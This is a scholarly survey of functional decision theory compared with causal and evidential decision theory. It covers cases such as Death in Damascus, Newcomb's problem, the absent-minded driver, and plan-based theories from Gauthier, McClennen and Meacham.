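CDT gives her unstable advice. If she is 90% confident that she will stay, she is also 90% confident that Death is in Damascus. Her choice does not affect where he is, so staying is worth 0.1 × $1,000 = $100 and fleeing is worth 0.9 × $1,000 − $1 = $899. But as she leans towards fleeing, she grows more confident that he is in Aleppo, and staying starts to look better.

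James Joyce, a causal theorist, uses Skyrms's model of deliberation to deal with this. The agent keeps adjusting her confidence that she will stay in Damascus until neither act looks better, which happens at 50.05%. Both acts are then worth $499.50, and Joyce permits either. Levinstein and Soares object that such an agent sometimes pays $1 to die in Aleppo when she could have died in Damascus for free. The $499.50 is based on a roughly even chance of escape, which she knows she does not have.

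An FDT agent treats Death's location as varying with the output of her function. She dies whether it returns "flee" or "stay", but fleeing also costs her $1, so she stays, as an evidentialist would.

Only a dollar is at stake there, but much more is at stake in a variant by Ahmed, in which fleeing is free and a stranger offers to sell the woman a coin for $1. Death can foresee whether she buys it but not how it lands. If she lets the coin choose her city, she has an even chance of surviving, so buying it is worth 0.5 × $1,000 − $1 = $499. A CDT agent refuses, because her probabilities that Death is in Damascus and in Aleppo add up to 1, so going to one of the two cities always looks worth at least $500. She keeps her dollar and dies, whereas an FDT agent or an evidentialist buys the coin. The CDT agent reasons like Oesterheld and Conitzer's buyer, who always thinks that at least one of the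 two boxes is worth its price.

Levinstein and Soares allow that some version of CDT might recommend the coin. Schwarz thinks that most causal theorists would deny that CDT goes wrong here at all. Death on Olympus, the case with the mountain, is meant to work against every standard version:

| | Death in Aleppo | Death in Damascus | Death on Olympus |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Go to Aleppo** | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
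| **Stay in Damascus** | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| **Climb Olympus** | −1 | −1 | 500 |

The climb costs $1,001, and talking with the gods after death is worth $1,501. Each city has a higher payoff than the mountain in every column of the payoff table, so climbing never looks best to a CDT agent, however she adjusts her probabilities. An FDT agent climbs and gets $500.

Levinstein and Soares name Spohn's theory as the one possible exception among causal theories, because in it the agent's decision can cause the prediction. Other causal theorists already accept the case's dominance reasoning in Newcomb's problem, so the case should persuade only those who find that reasoning less convincing when it leads to a certain and pointless death.

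### What can influence a function

Levinstein and Soares have the agent intervene on a node that represents FDT applied to her probabilities and graph. A function's inputs determine its output, so no gene or lesion can cause what it returns. This changes how they treat two well-known cases.

In Egan's story, an agent can press a button that kills all psychopaths. FDT's advice to her depends on a view about what psychopathy is. If being a psychopath consists in what a person would do in various circumstances, the output of the agent's function determines both whether she presses the button and whether she is a psychopath. She reasons that if she pressed it, she would be one, so she doesn't press it. This reasoning doesn't apply if psychopathy is a brain condition that sometimes moves people's hands without involving their reasoning.

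Joyce's "Murder Lesion" is more like that alternative. A woman has a gun aimed at a despot and cares only about her fellow citizens. Hitting him is worth 10 to her, missing is worth −30, and not shooting is worth 0. One person in five has a lesion that makes people bolder but also makes their hands shake. Of those with the lesion, 80% shoot, and all of them miss. Of those without it, 10% shoot, and all of them hit.

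Two thirds of the people who shoot have the lesion, so shooting is worth about −16.7 on average, and an evidentialist who goes by that figure doesn't shoot. A CDT agent who deliberates as Joyce recommends begins to favour shooting, which makes her more confident that she has the lesion. She stops deliberating when her confidence reaches 25%, where shooting is worth 0.25 × (−30) + 0.75 × 10 = 0 and either act is permissible.

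According to Levinstein and Soares, the story leaves out how the lesion affects behaviour, which an FDT agent needs to know. If the lesion cannot change what FDT recommends, it must affect her behaviour in some other way. They suggest that everyone has a built-in procedure that sometimes shoots or holds fire automatically and otherwise follows FDT. The agent ignores the automatic cases because her reasoning makes no difference to them. In the remaining cases, one person in five has the lesion, so the expected value of shooting is 0.2 × (−30) + 0.8 × 10 = 2, and she shoots.

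People who shoot may do worse on average than people who don't. Levinstein and Soares accept this, because the difference comes from factors that an FDT agent does not control. Two-boxers explain the wealth of one-boxers in a similar way, so average payoffs alone cannot decide between the theories. FDT's supporters also have to rely on their view of what an agent controls. Levinstein and Soares acknowledge that other ways of completing the story could have different correct answers.

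### Two calculators and a missing node

Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory, a predecessor of FDT, already placed a function in a causal graph. *A Comparison of Decision Algorithms on Newcomblike Problems* (Altair, 2013) explains why with an imaginary example, in which Mayan engineers and Chinese cartographers independently build calculating machines and use them to multiply 758,439 by 990,452. An observer who hasn't worked out the product is 50% confident that its third digit is even. If she sees an odd third digit on the Chinese machine, she should become almost certain that the Mayan machine shows one too.

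Altair gets this result by adding a node to her graph for the product itself, with an arrow to each output. If the graph had no connection between the machines, seeing one output would leave her 50% confident about the other. A common physical cause for the two designs wouldn't fix this, because once she has inspected both machines and knows that each multiplies correctly, their shared history gives her no further information, and the graph again treats the outputs as independent. An agent who follows timeless decision theory likewise adds a node for the output of her own decision procedure, and she intervenes on it.

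The example gives good reason to think that an observer needs such a node to form sensible beliefs, but intervening on the node needs further justification. She can learn what the product is, but nobody can set it to a different value, and the example doesn't show what would follow if somebody did.

Levinstein and Soares admit that a complete version of FDT needs "a non-trivial theory of logical counterfactuals and algorithmic similarity". Logical counterfactuals are counterpossibles about logic or mathematics. FDT needs a theory of similarity because a predictor may run only a rough approximation of the agent's reasoning, and the agent must know how closely the approximation's output matches her own. Levinstein and Soares leave both theories to later work and say that the right dependencies are clear in the cases they discuss. The dependencies are clear there largely because the two authors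 stipulate how Death or the predictor works.

The post *stop doing decision theory without metaphysics* argues that even a satisfactory account of logical counterfactuals would yield only "Self-FDT", whose followers reliably cooperate with copies that share their exact source code. Self-FDT would give no clear advice to two people who reason in roughly the same way.

### Which conditional an FDT agent uses

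Schwarz refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a philosophy journal. He recommended major revisions, the editors rejected the paper, and he published parts of his report in *On Functional Decision Theory*. He complains that Yudkowsky and Soares conflate two questions an agent might ask: what would happen if she took one box, and what would happen if FDT recommended taking one box.

If an FDT agent asks what would happen if she performed an act, FDT seems to be a special case of CDT, because many causal theorists define an act's expected value that way. They and FDT's supporters would disagree only about what would happen. Yudkowsky and Soares would then have to defend some surprising claims, such as that an agent who sees that transparent box B is empty would get a million dollars if she took only B. Schwarz grants that English allows a "backtracking" reading, on which one reasons from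 the act back to what must have led to it, and that this reading might make their claim true if the predictor is very reliable. But he thinks it is more natural to say that she would get an empty box.

A theorist can also base decisions on counterfactual conditionals rather than causation without adopting FDT. In *Counterfactual Decision Theory*, Hedden (2022) argues that a person should choose by what would be true if she acted, even where this differs from what her act would cause. For example, if determinism is true, then either the past or the laws would have been different had she acted otherwise, although she cannot cause either to be different. Hedden's view differs from FDT because its conditionals are about the person's act, not the output of the function she implements.

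Schwarz adds that FDT's advice on blackmail cannot come from asking what would happen if the agent performed a given act. An FDT agent refuses to pay because people who refuse rarely receive a demand. But someone who receives no demand has nothing to refuse, so the agent is judging refusal by situations in which she does not refuse. Those situations cannot be what would happen if she refused, since it is trivially true that if she refused, she would refuse. Schwarz therefore advises FDT's supporters to drop all conditionals about acts and ask only what would happen if FDT gave a particular answer.

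The formal definition in *Cheating Death in Damascus* partly fits this advice. Levinstein and Soares consider what state of the world would result if the agent's algorithm, given its inputs, returned each act. But they then value each state as if the agent also performed the act in it, so their formula for the termite letter subtracts $1,000 even when no letter comes and the homeowner pays nothing. Yudkowsky and Soares's formula avoids this because it assigns values directly to outcomes.

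Some readers of the report defended FDT in the comments. One cited a LessWrong reply by the user dxu, who argues that an agent facing a demand may be only a hypothetical person the blackmailer is thinking about. Whether she is real then depends on whether she pays, so refusing can prevent the demand from ever being made. Schwarz answers that he is sure he is the real version of himself and that nothing he does could make him merely hypothetical. I think dxu's argument has some force if the predictor runs a detailed simulation, but little if the blackmailer simply knows the agent's reputation.

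Schwarz also asks how much else changes when an agent supposes that FDT gives a different answer to her present problem. If its answers to other problems can change too, she might choose an act because of the benefits of a different act in another problem. He doubts Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that FDT can use Joyce's proof that certain conditions on rational preference lead to maximising expected value. Joyce assumes that when an agent supposes she performs an act, she is certain, under that supposition, that she performs it. An FDT agent who supposes that her function returns "refuse" may instead expect never to receive a demand, and so never to refuse one.

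### Supposing the impossible

Kocurek explains when an FDT agent's question becomes a counterpossible. Suppose δ names the particular function she actually uses. If δ in fact returns "one-box", then "if δ returned 'two-box'" has an impossible "if" clause.

The impossibility comes from using δ as a name that always refers to the same function. The number of planets might have been nine, because "the number of planets" would then have referred to a different number, but the number eight could not have been nine. Similarly, "my decision algorithm" refers to a different function in a situation where the agent thinks differently, so the easier reading Schwarz suggested involves nothing impossible.

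Under some modest assumptions, the two readings are equivalent only if the agent remains certain that she uses δ even while supposing that her algorithm gives a different answer. Kocurek calls this condition "Counterfactual Robustness". Few people meet it. Someone might after years of therapy or brain scans, as might a decision theorist who would follow her favourite theory whatever it recommended. Artificial agents are likelier to meet it, and FDT was originally developed to guide them.

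Kocurek argues that the easier reading, besides recommending one-boxing, gives FDT's usual answers in the smoking lesion and Death in Damascus. He does not test it on the prisoner's dilemma between copies, where it may fail. If an agent imagines having a different algorithm, one that defects, nothing in that supposition implies that the algorithm of her copy in another room would differ too. It would differ if something earlier had shaped both of them differently, but then she would need a common cause, as Spohn does. An FDT agent does not need one, because she supposes that the one function they share returns something else. This inference suggests that FDT's supporters cannot entirely replace the impossible supposition with the possible one.

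For agents who do need counterpossibles, Kocurek thinks the difficulty is solvable. Philosophers have proposed several ways to evaluate such conditionals:

- They compare impossible worlds by how closely they resemble the actual one.
- They add nodes for necessary facts to causal models.
- They treat the speaker as temporarily reinterpreting her own words, an approach that Kocurek developed with Ethan Jerzak.

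Kocurek uses reinterpretation to answer another of Schwarz's worries, that supposing a contradiction breaks the laws of probability. An agent who supposes that A and not-A are both true seems to give each a probability of 1, but the probabilities of a statement and its negation must add up to 1. Kocurek replies that the agent's "not" need not mean what the theorist's "not" means, so within her supposition she can be certain of both sentences as she now interprets them. The theorist describing her still gives probability 0 to "A is true and A is not true" in the ordinary sense, so the laws hold.

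The same approach suggests how an agent could work out what follows from an impossible supposition. She looks for reinterpretations that make the "if" clause true and checks whether the rest of the conditional is also true under them. But she can use only reasonable reinterpretations, and Kocurek concedes that what counts as reasonable depends on context. He also suggests that engineers could have artificial agents learn which dependencies work best in typical situations. He concludes that the problem is solvable but the choice among solutions is open. As a causal theorist, he grants FDT's verdicts only for the sake of argument.

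Topper (2020), in *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, defends FDT itself and denies that it is the only theory that requires impossible suppositions. Suppose an agent's decision function f, given the problem x, returns the act b. When she asks what would happen if she chose a different act c, she is in effect supposing that f(x) = c, which is impossible. Topper argues that any deterministic agent who compares options must make such suppositions, whichever theory she follows.

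Schwarz would reject that description. When he considers taking one box, he imagines a situation in which his decision procedure leads him to take one box, and he sees nothing impossible in it. Kocurek's distinction suggests that Schwarz is right about most people and that Topper is right about agents who are certain which function they compute. Topper would settle the wider dispute by adopting whichever theory produces the most utility, and he has the theories compete in a simulated evolutionary environment. But philosophers also disagree about how to measure success, as the argument about one-boxers' wealth showed.

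### A node for the decision rule

MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, show how to compare the theories in diagrams. They are computer scientists at Imperial College London and Google DeepMind. In a mechanised causal graph, every ordinary variable has a second node, its mechanism, which determines how the variable responds to its causes. The mechanism of the agent's act is her decision rule, which determines what she does after each possible observation.

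Let R be the decision rule, U the agent's payoff, and E expected value. EDT and CDT keep their usual formulas, but an FDT agent now chooses the rule r that maximizes E[U | do(R = r)].

MacDermott and colleagues read FDT as CDT with two changes. The agent chooses a policy without taking her observation as given, and the arrows in her graph can represent logical as well as physical dependence. Their definition corresponds to the version of FDT that ranks whole policies, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares's published formula ranks single outputs.

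In their graph of Newcomb's problem, the decision rule replaces the agent's predisposition. One arrow runs from the rule to the act, and another runs from the rule to the predictor's mechanism, which determines the prediction and so the contents of box B. An evidentialist treats her act as evidence about her rule, a CDT agent cuts the arrow from the rule to the act, and an FDT agent sets the rule itself.

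With transparent boxes, the graph has an extra arrow from the prediction to the act, because the agent sees what is in B before she chooses. Taking the contents as given blocks the evidentialist's route from act to rule to prediction, but not the FDT agent's route from rule to prediction. MacDermott and colleagues point out that an agent who chose a rule but took the full box as given would still take both boxes.

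Their graphs also expose a flaw in some versions of this puzzle. If the predictor tries to foresee the act itself, an agent can make him wrong every time by taking only B when it is empty and both boxes when it is full. The graph then contains a cycle, because the prediction influences the act and the act determines the prediction. MacDermott and colleagues remove the cycle by making the prediction depend on the agent's rule, for example on what she would do if she saw that B was full.

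For the prisoner's dilemma between copies, they imagine two agents with the same source code, which a computer compiles into each agent's rule. They draw two graphs of the problem. In the physical graph, the source code is a common cause of both rules. An agent who intervenes on her own rule cuts the arrow to it from the source code and leaves her copy's rule unchanged, so she defects. In the logical graph, an arrow runs from her rule to her copy's, because intervening on her rule changes how the code compiles everywhere, so she cooperates.

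Combining each kind of dependence with each treatment of observations gives six theories. An "updateful" agent takes her observation as given, and an "updateless" agent does not:

| | Newcomb's problem | Transparent boxes | Copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| **EDT** | One box | Both boxes | Cooperates |
| **CDT** | Both boxes | Both boxes | Defects |
| **Updateful FDT** | One box | Both boxes | Cooperates |
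| **Updateless EDT** | One box | One box | Cooperates |
| **Updateless CDT** | One box | One box | Defects |
| **FDT** | One box | One box | Cooperates |

Updateless CDT separates the two changes. Its agent takes one box in both versions of Newcomb's problem without any logical dependence, because the prediction physically depends on her rule. Spohn gets a similar result by adding a decision node. Of these problems, only the prisoner's dilemma with a copy requires logical dependence, so it is a better test than Newcomb's problem of whether a theorist shares FDT's central idea.

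MacDermott and colleagues believe that nobody had published the updateful version of FDT before. It would suit a theorist who accepts logical dependence but finds it absurd to leave behind money that the agent can see. It also differs from EDT, since an agent who follows it would refuse to pay after receiving the termite letter.

### Learning what depends on a function

The graphs also make it easier to ask how an agent could learn the facts she needs. An evidentialist can watch similar agents face the same problem and record what they do and what they get. A CDT agent can rely on an experiment in which an outsider assigns acts at random, so that no predictor can foresee them. For updateless CDT, the outsider assigns decision rules instead.

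An FDT agent has no comparable experiment. MacDermott and colleagues call this the agent's "epistemic problem" and write that nobody can yet say, even in principle, how the agent would find out what depends logically on what. An engineer could edit the source code that two copies of a program share and watch both change, but she would learn what happens when a different program runs, whereas an FDT agent asks what would follow if the same program returned something else.

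Levinstein and Soares are more hopeful, suggesting that an agent can infer some of the dependencies from her conditional probabilities. These help show which things vary together, but not whether a correlation comes from her function or from something like a lesion. The online forum post *operationalizing fdt* tries to close this gap by defining the "do" operation for logical facts, with Parfit's hitchhiker as an example.

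MacDermott and colleagues suggest updateless EDT as a probable substitute for FDT. An agent who follows it evaluates whole rules by ordinary correlations, so she needs no logical interventions. They think she would disagree with an FDT agent only in problems that philosophers suspect are badly defined, such as the smoking lesion. If they are right, an evidentialist could reach nearly all of FDT's recommendations by no longer taking her observations as given. They recommend their graphs for comparing theories and for analysing the incentives of machine-learning systems, and do not argue that FDT is the correct theory of rational choice.

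### New tests in 2026

Two papers from 2026 give different answers to questions that FDT's supporters ask. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) introduces "personal decision theory" and compares how well theories do when a whole population of agents has to follow each one. It shows that personal decision theory does best under certain assumptions. This test resembles the argument that FDT agents do better on average than followers of other theories. But a theory can win such a test without treating agents as functions, and a causal theorist can still deny that a person should follow the theory that would be best for everyone to follow.

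*When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) describes a version of Newcomb's problem that could happen in real life. Its author calls FDT "an interesting alternative" to CDT and EDT but hopes to lead readers to CDT's answer through a series of four problems:

1. A lesion causes cancer and a desire to smoke.
2. A lesion causes cancer and affects the decision rule that a person uses.
3. A predictor makes the same prediction for every participant.
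4. A predictor makes a separate prediction for each participant, as in the standard Newcomb's problem.

Almost everyone accepts CDT's advice about the lesion that affects desire. The author asks anyone who rejects CDT's advice in the standard problem to say where in the series they begin to disagree.

An FDT agent has a fairly clear answer, at least by inference from Levinstein and Soares. A lesion might determine whether somebody follows FDT, but it cannot change what FDT recommends, so she smokes in both lesion problems. When everybody gets the same prediction, it usually doesn't depend on any one participant's function, so she takes both boxes, unless so many participants reason as she does that their shared function determines the prediction. She starts to disagree with CDT when the prediction depends on her own reasoning.

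The author also argues that if "Why ain'cha rich?" counts against CDT in the realistic version, it counts equally against FDT. Presumably the predictor in that version does not model how each person reasons, so an FDT agent, like a CDT agent, takes both boxes and usually misses the million.

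## Choosing a plan or disposition instead of a single act

An FDT agent decides how to respond to two full boxes without taking for granted that she is looking at them. This part of FDT doesn't depend on the idea of a shared function. Several academics had already argued that people should evaluate plans or dispositions instead of single acts, mostly without mentioning algorithms. They disagree about what the agent should evaluate, from what point in time, and with which probabilities.

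### Gauthier's constrained maximiser

David Gauthier tries to show in *Morals by Agreement* (1986) that self-interested people have reason to keep their agreements. He compares two dispositions. A straightforward maximiser always does what serves her best at the time. A constrained maximiser cooperates with people she expects to cooperate in return, even when she could gain by cheating them. With everyone else she behaves like a straightforward maximiser.

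Gauthier assumes that people are "translucent", meaning that others can judge their dispositions more accurately than by guessing, but not infallibly. If people could judge each other's dispositions perfectly, constrained maximisers would cooperate among themselves and nobody would trust a cheat, but cheats would do better than constrained maximisers if people could not judge dispositions at all.

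Let r be the share of constrained maximisers in the population. Let p be the probability that two of them recognise each other and cooperate. Let q be the probability that a constrained maximiser takes a cheat for one of her own kind while the cheat sees what she is and exploits her. With the payoffs 3, 2, 1 and 0, everyone starts from the 1 that joint defection brings. A constrained maximiser gains 1 by cooperating successfully and loses 1 when a cheat exploits her, while a cheat gains 2 from each victim. Their average payoffs are:

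- Constrained: 1 + rp − (1 − r)q
- Straightforward: 1 + 2rq

The first is larger if p/q > (1 + r)/r. Gauthier states the condition for any prisoner's dilemma. If cheating a cooperator is worth 1, being cheated 0, joint defection u′ and joint cooperation u″, constraint pays when

p/q > (1 − u′)/(u″ − u′) + (1 − r)u′ / [r(u″ − u′)].

Suppose two constrained maximisers who meet cooperate with probability p = 0.8, and a cheat who meets one exploits them with probability q = 0.2. Constrained maximisers then do better than cheats on average if they make up more than a third of the population. If they make up half, they average 1.3 and cheats average 1.2. If they make up only a fifth, they average 1.0 and cheats average 1.08.

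The agent in this calculation uses her own estimates of r, p and q to compare dispositions, as if she were choosing one before meeting anybody. A follower of CDT can accept the whole calculation, because a disposition that others can see affects how they treat her. She would submit FairBot to a programming contest for much the same reason. Gauthier goes beyond CDT by adding that an act is rational if it expresses a disposition that it was rational to have.

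Gauthier does not appeal to logical dependence between the players' decisions, so his theory does not settle whether two constrained maximisers will cooperate. Each cooperates if she expects the other to, so they may both cooperate or both defect, depending on what they expect. If an FDT agent knows that she faces her exact copy, she only has to compare mutual cooperation with mutual defection, because the two will choose alike.

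### Resolute choice

Edward McClennen's *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990) concerns people who make a series of choices over time. Unlike the sophisticated chooser whom Spohn criticises, McClennen's resolute chooser picks the plan that looks best at the outset, given her probabilities at that time, and carries it out because she chose it, even at steps where another act would look better if she considered that step alone. McClennen therefore rejects separability, the assumption that a person should treat the rest of a plan as if it were a new problem.

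Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, discusses a case by Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne that shows how valuable resolve can be. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces, each half the size of the one before, and offers them to Eve one at a time, faster and faster, finishing within two minutes. The whole apple is worth 1 to her. If she accepts infinitely many pieces, God will expel her from Eden, an outcome worth −10 to her.

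Each time, Eve reasons that one more piece cannot turn a finite number into an infinite one, so she may as well eat it. She accepts them all and ends with a utility of −9. If she had resolved to stop after the hundredth piece and kept to it, she would have had almost the whole apple and stayed in Eden. Both CDT and EDT lead her to accept every piece if she regards her choices about the pieces as independent.

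McClennen's agent keeps to her plan because it was the best plan. Spohn's agent in the toxin puzzle also keeps to an earlier decision, but Spohn justifies this by the decision's effects. McClennen's theory requires the agent to have already made a plan, so it doesn't help someone who faces a situation unexpectedly.

### Meacham's cohesive decision theory

Arntzenius and his co-authors attribute Eve's expulsion to her inability to bind herself irrevocably to a course of action, not to a fault in decision theory. Meacham generalizes this defense in his Binding Principle, under which a bad result does not count against a theory if the theory gives that result only for agents who cannot bind themselves.

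The principle favours evidentialists. An evidentialist who can bind herself avoids her losses with the transparent boxes and the baseball bets, so neither case counts against EDT any longer. CDT still has a problem. If the predictor made his prediction before a causal decision theorist was born, she can't affect it by binding herself, so she takes both boxes.

Meacham rejects the principle. He argues that giving Eve the option of binding herself changes her problem, so it shows only that she would have been fine in a different situation. He compares this to excusing CDT's difficulties in Death in Damascus because someone who could toss a coin would escape them. Eve's inability to bind herself would be a good excuse if no rule could save her without binding, but he constructs one that does.

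He calls it cohesive decision theory. A comprehensive strategy assigns an act to every decision problem the agent could face, where a problem consists of her beliefs, her values and the acts available. The cohesive expected utility of a strategy S is

Σ ic(w : S) · iu(w),

where the sum runs over possible worlds w, and ic and iu are the agent's initial probabilities and initial utilities. The colon can stand for ordinary conditional probability or for a causal supposition, which gives an evidential and a causal version of the theory. She finds the best strategy and does what it assigns to the problem in front of her. In effect she does what she would have bound herself to do, as Yudkowsky and Soares later recommended. Unlike the agents of McClennen and Gauthier, she needs no earlier plan and no special willpower.

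An agent who chooses a plan by her earlier probabilities may seem to ignore what she has learned since. MacAskill raises this objection to FDT in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, using the example of someone who used to think she preferred avocado sandwiches to hummus ones, but has since tasted both and found that she prefers hummus. If she goes by her earlier probabilities, it seems that she should order avocado. Demski replies that the best policy is to order whichever one she turns out to like. Meacham had already made the same point about his strategies, which are functions of the agent's current beliefs. The agent ranks the strategies by her old probabilities, but what she does under the top-ranked strategy depends on what she now believes.

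The choice of starting point is harder to defend. Meacham thinks it would be arbitrary to use whatever probabilities a person happened to have first. He prefers "ur-priors", the probabilities she ought to have if she had no evidence. Some philosophers think there is only one such set. Others think that people may differ, in which case two followers of the theory with the same evidence could disagree about what to do.

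The two versions of Meacham's theory closely resemble the updateless EDT and updateless CDT that MacDermott and colleagues later defined. Both differ from FDT in some cases. The causal version recommends defecting against an exact copy, and the evidential version presumably recommends not smoking in smoking-lesion cases where the agent cannot detect her own desire. Meacham also sketches an extension that coordinates the acts of different people through a single global strategy covering every possible agent. This is closer to FDT's idea of one function running in many places, though he doesn't describe it that way.

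### The absent-minded driver

In 1997 the economists Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein published a problem in which a person's best plan conflicts with his reasoning along the way, although his values never change. A driver is going home on a motorway with two exits. The first leads to a bad neighbourhood (worth 0), the second leads home (worth 4), and if he takes neither he sleeps at a motel (worth 1). The exits look alike, and when he reaches one he cannot remember whether he has already passed the other.

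He cannot plan to leave at the second exit, because he won't know which exit he is at. He can only choose a probability c of continuing at each exit. He gets home with probability c(1 − c) and reaches the motel with probability c², so the plan is worth 4c(1 − c) + c² = 4c − 3c². The best choice is c = 2/3, which is worth 4/3, compared with 0 for always leaving and 1 for always continuing.

Now suppose he can't randomise, and so plans to continue. At an exit, he thinks it is equally likely to be the first or the second. Leaving then seems worth 0.5 × 4 = 2, more than the motel. But he will think the same at the first exit, where leaving gets him nothing. As Battigalli (1997) notes, Piccione and Rubinstein's point is that the best plan may be time inconsistent even if the person's preferences stay the same.

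If he can randomise, whether the conflict remains depends on how he forms beliefs about where he is. Philosophers know the two main methods from the Sleeping Beauty problem, in which experimenters wake a woman once or twice depending on a coin toss, and she cannot remember an earlier waking. "Thirders" give probability 1/3 to the outcome with one waking, and "halvers" give it 1/2.

A driver who generalises thirding weights each exit by how often he expects to be there. If he follows the best plan, he reaches the first exit every time and the second two thirds of the time, so he gives the first a probability of 3/5 and the second 2/5. If he also follows CDT, he assumes that his present choice doesn't affect what he does at the other exit. Leaving is then worth 2/5 × 4 = 8/5. Continuing is worth 2 at the first exit, since he will leave at the next with probability 1/3, and 1 at the second,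 for a total of 3/5 × 2 + 2/5 × 1 = 8/5. He is indifferent, so he has no reason to depart from the plan.

Every journey here passes an exit, so a halver gives each complete journey the probability it had at the outset. An evidentialist halver assumes that whatever probability c of continuing he adopts now, he adopts at both exits. He therefore maximises 4c − 3c², the formula he used when planning, and continues with probability 2/3.

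The other two pairings lead the driver away from the best plan. An evidentialist thirder counts the second exit twice, because he gives it extra weight and also treats his choice as evidence of what he does there. The 2017 paper *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?* describes the same double counting in another game. Here, the driver maximises (8c − 6c²)/(1 + c), so he continues about 53% of the time and averages about 1.28 instead of 1.33. A CDT halver who divides each journey's probability equally between the exits it passes gives the first exit a probability of 2/3. He therefore expects 5/3 from continuing and 4/3 from leaving, so he prefers to continue.

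| | Thirding | Halving |
|---|---|---|
| **CDT** | Keeps to the best plan | Prefers to continue |
| **EDT** | Continues too rarely | Keeps to the best plan |

Oesterheld and Conitzer proved in 2022 that the two successful pairings work in every one-player game with imperfect recall, where the player may forget what she did or knew. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2023) restates the result. An evidentialist who uses generalised "double halving" always accepts a best plan, and a CDT agent who uses generalised thirding accepts any plan that the evidentialist accepts.

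The reverse does not hold. In their example, a player wins 5 by choosing "left" and then "right" at two points that she cannot tell apart, and then choosing correctly at a later stage. Suppose that she always picks a third option, which is worth nothing. A CDT agent has no reason to change, because departing from this policy once never wins anything. An evidentialist sees that she could randomize evenly between left and right, which wins 5 a quarter of the time and has an expected value of 1.25.

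Evidentialists can get stuck too. In the same game, moving from a safe plan worth 1 to the plan worth 1.25 requires changing what the player does at both stages. An evidentialist considers a change at one stage while holding the other fixed, and neither change helps by itself. The version of FDT that ranks one output at a time could presumably get stuck in the same way, which is a reason to prefer the version that ranks whole policies. However, Tewolde and colleagues show that no efficient general method for finding the best plan exists unless a widely held conjecture in computer science is false.

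*Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024) argues for judging artificial agents and teams by the value of their plan at the start, even when each can control only its choice at one point. That suits FDT, since two exits where the same function decides are like two rooms containing the same person.

### Being inside the prediction

Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, extend this method to Newcomb's problem. Suppose the predictor simulates the agent, and the simulation can't tell that it is one. If the agent thinks she is equally likely to be the simulation or the real person, one-boxing has a 50% chance of putting $1,000,000 in the box and a 50% chance of costing her $1,000. A CDT agent therefore values one-boxing at $499,500 more than two-boxing (0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000).

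A predictor who is right 75% of the time behaves as if he tossed a coin, ran a simulation on tails and filled the box at random on heads. A thirder gives probability 1/3 to being the simulation, and the expected value of one-boxing is still about $332,667 higher than that of two-boxing.

The method can handle stranger kinds of dependence. In one of their examples, a woman and her twin face a prisoner's dilemma, and the twin makes her choice twice without remembering the first time. The twin's probability of cooperating is what it would be if, each time, she simulated the woman three times, copied the majority choice with probability 5/6 and did the opposite otherwise. There would be six simulations across the two choices, so a thirder in the woman's position assigns probability 1/7 to being the real woman.

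Cooper and colleagues prove that the best plan is always one that a CDT agent could accept, provided that the other party's behaviour varies smoothly with the agent's. Their approaches fail when that behaviour changes abruptly, as with a predictor who rewards only people who are certain to one-box. In some of these cases, no reasonable rule for beliefs about one's own location would work.

They use "the best plan" to mean the plan an evidentialist would choose in advance. A causal theorist's best plan depends on whether she imagines making it before or after the predictor gathers his evidence.

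They also distinguish their view from FDT. An FDT agent thinks she determines both the prediction and the act, while their agent thinks she determines only one of them and does not know which. A CDT agent can reach FDT's verdict this way only if she takes seriously the possibility that she is part of someone else's forecast. That depends on how detailed the forecast is, as with dxu's argument about blackmail.

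### Success as the standard

Preston Greene evaluates decision theories instead of plans. In *Success-First Decision Theories* (2018), he argues that evidentialists' wealth in Newcomb's problem doesn't vindicate EDT, because their success doesn't carry over to other cases. He wants a theory whose followers get rich in Newcomb problems and also do well elsewhere. He defends this standard with an experimental approach to decision theory, which judges a theory by how its followers fare, whatever account of expected utility it uses. He makes the comparison before anyone knows which problem they are in. For probabilities, he uses the frequencies an observer would find among each theory's followers, regardless of what an individual follower believes.

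Meacham discusses a related test from Skyrms, who asked when a decision rule would recommend itself. EDT fails this test in the version of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, because an evidentialist choosing a rule in advance would prefer one that gives FDT's answer.

The difficulty for Greene is that success depends on which problems people meet. Schwarz illustrates this in *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem* with a case he calls "Newcomb's Revenge". A demon predicts what the agent would do in the ordinary Newcomb's problem, then puts a million dollars in the opaque box if she would take both boxes and leaves it empty if she would take one. Everyone takes both boxes in the Revenge, but people who would two-box in the ordinary problem leave with $1,001,000, while those who would one-box leave with $1,000.

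Schwarz sees no reason to call the Revenge less fair than the original. If the demons are infallible and the agent is equally likely to meet each problem, a two-boxer would get $1,000 more over the pair. One reader replied that situations like Newcomb's are common, since they arise whenever somebody decides whether to trust us, while people who punish trustworthiness are rare. That is a sensible point about our world, but it makes the choice of theory partly a factual question. An FDT agent could accept this. If she considers every situation in which her output matters, and thinks the Revenge is as likely as the original, she should two-box in both.

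Schwarz makes a similar point in *On Functional Decision Theory* by imagining an engineer who wants to build an agent that will do well over its lifetime. If someone punishes FDT agents, the engineer should build a different kind of agent. MacAskill adds that the best procedure for a human is a collection of rough habits, since nobody could calculate expected utilities all day.

### Useful dispositions and irrational acts

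Critics of these theories accept that some dispositions are useful but deny that this makes the resulting acts rational. Derek Parfit defended this distinction in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) with an example from the economist Thomas Schelling. A robber threatens to kill a man's children unless the man opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him irrational for a while, so that threats no longer influence him and the robber gains nothing by making them. Parfit held that taking the drug is rational, but that what the man does under its influence is irrational.

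Schwarz applies the same distinction to binding. He is inclined to agree that an ideally rational agent who expected to face Newcomb's problem would bind herself to one-box. When the time came, however, she would carry out the plan like an automaton, without deciding anything. A rational agent may therefore end up one-boxing, although she can't rationally decide to.

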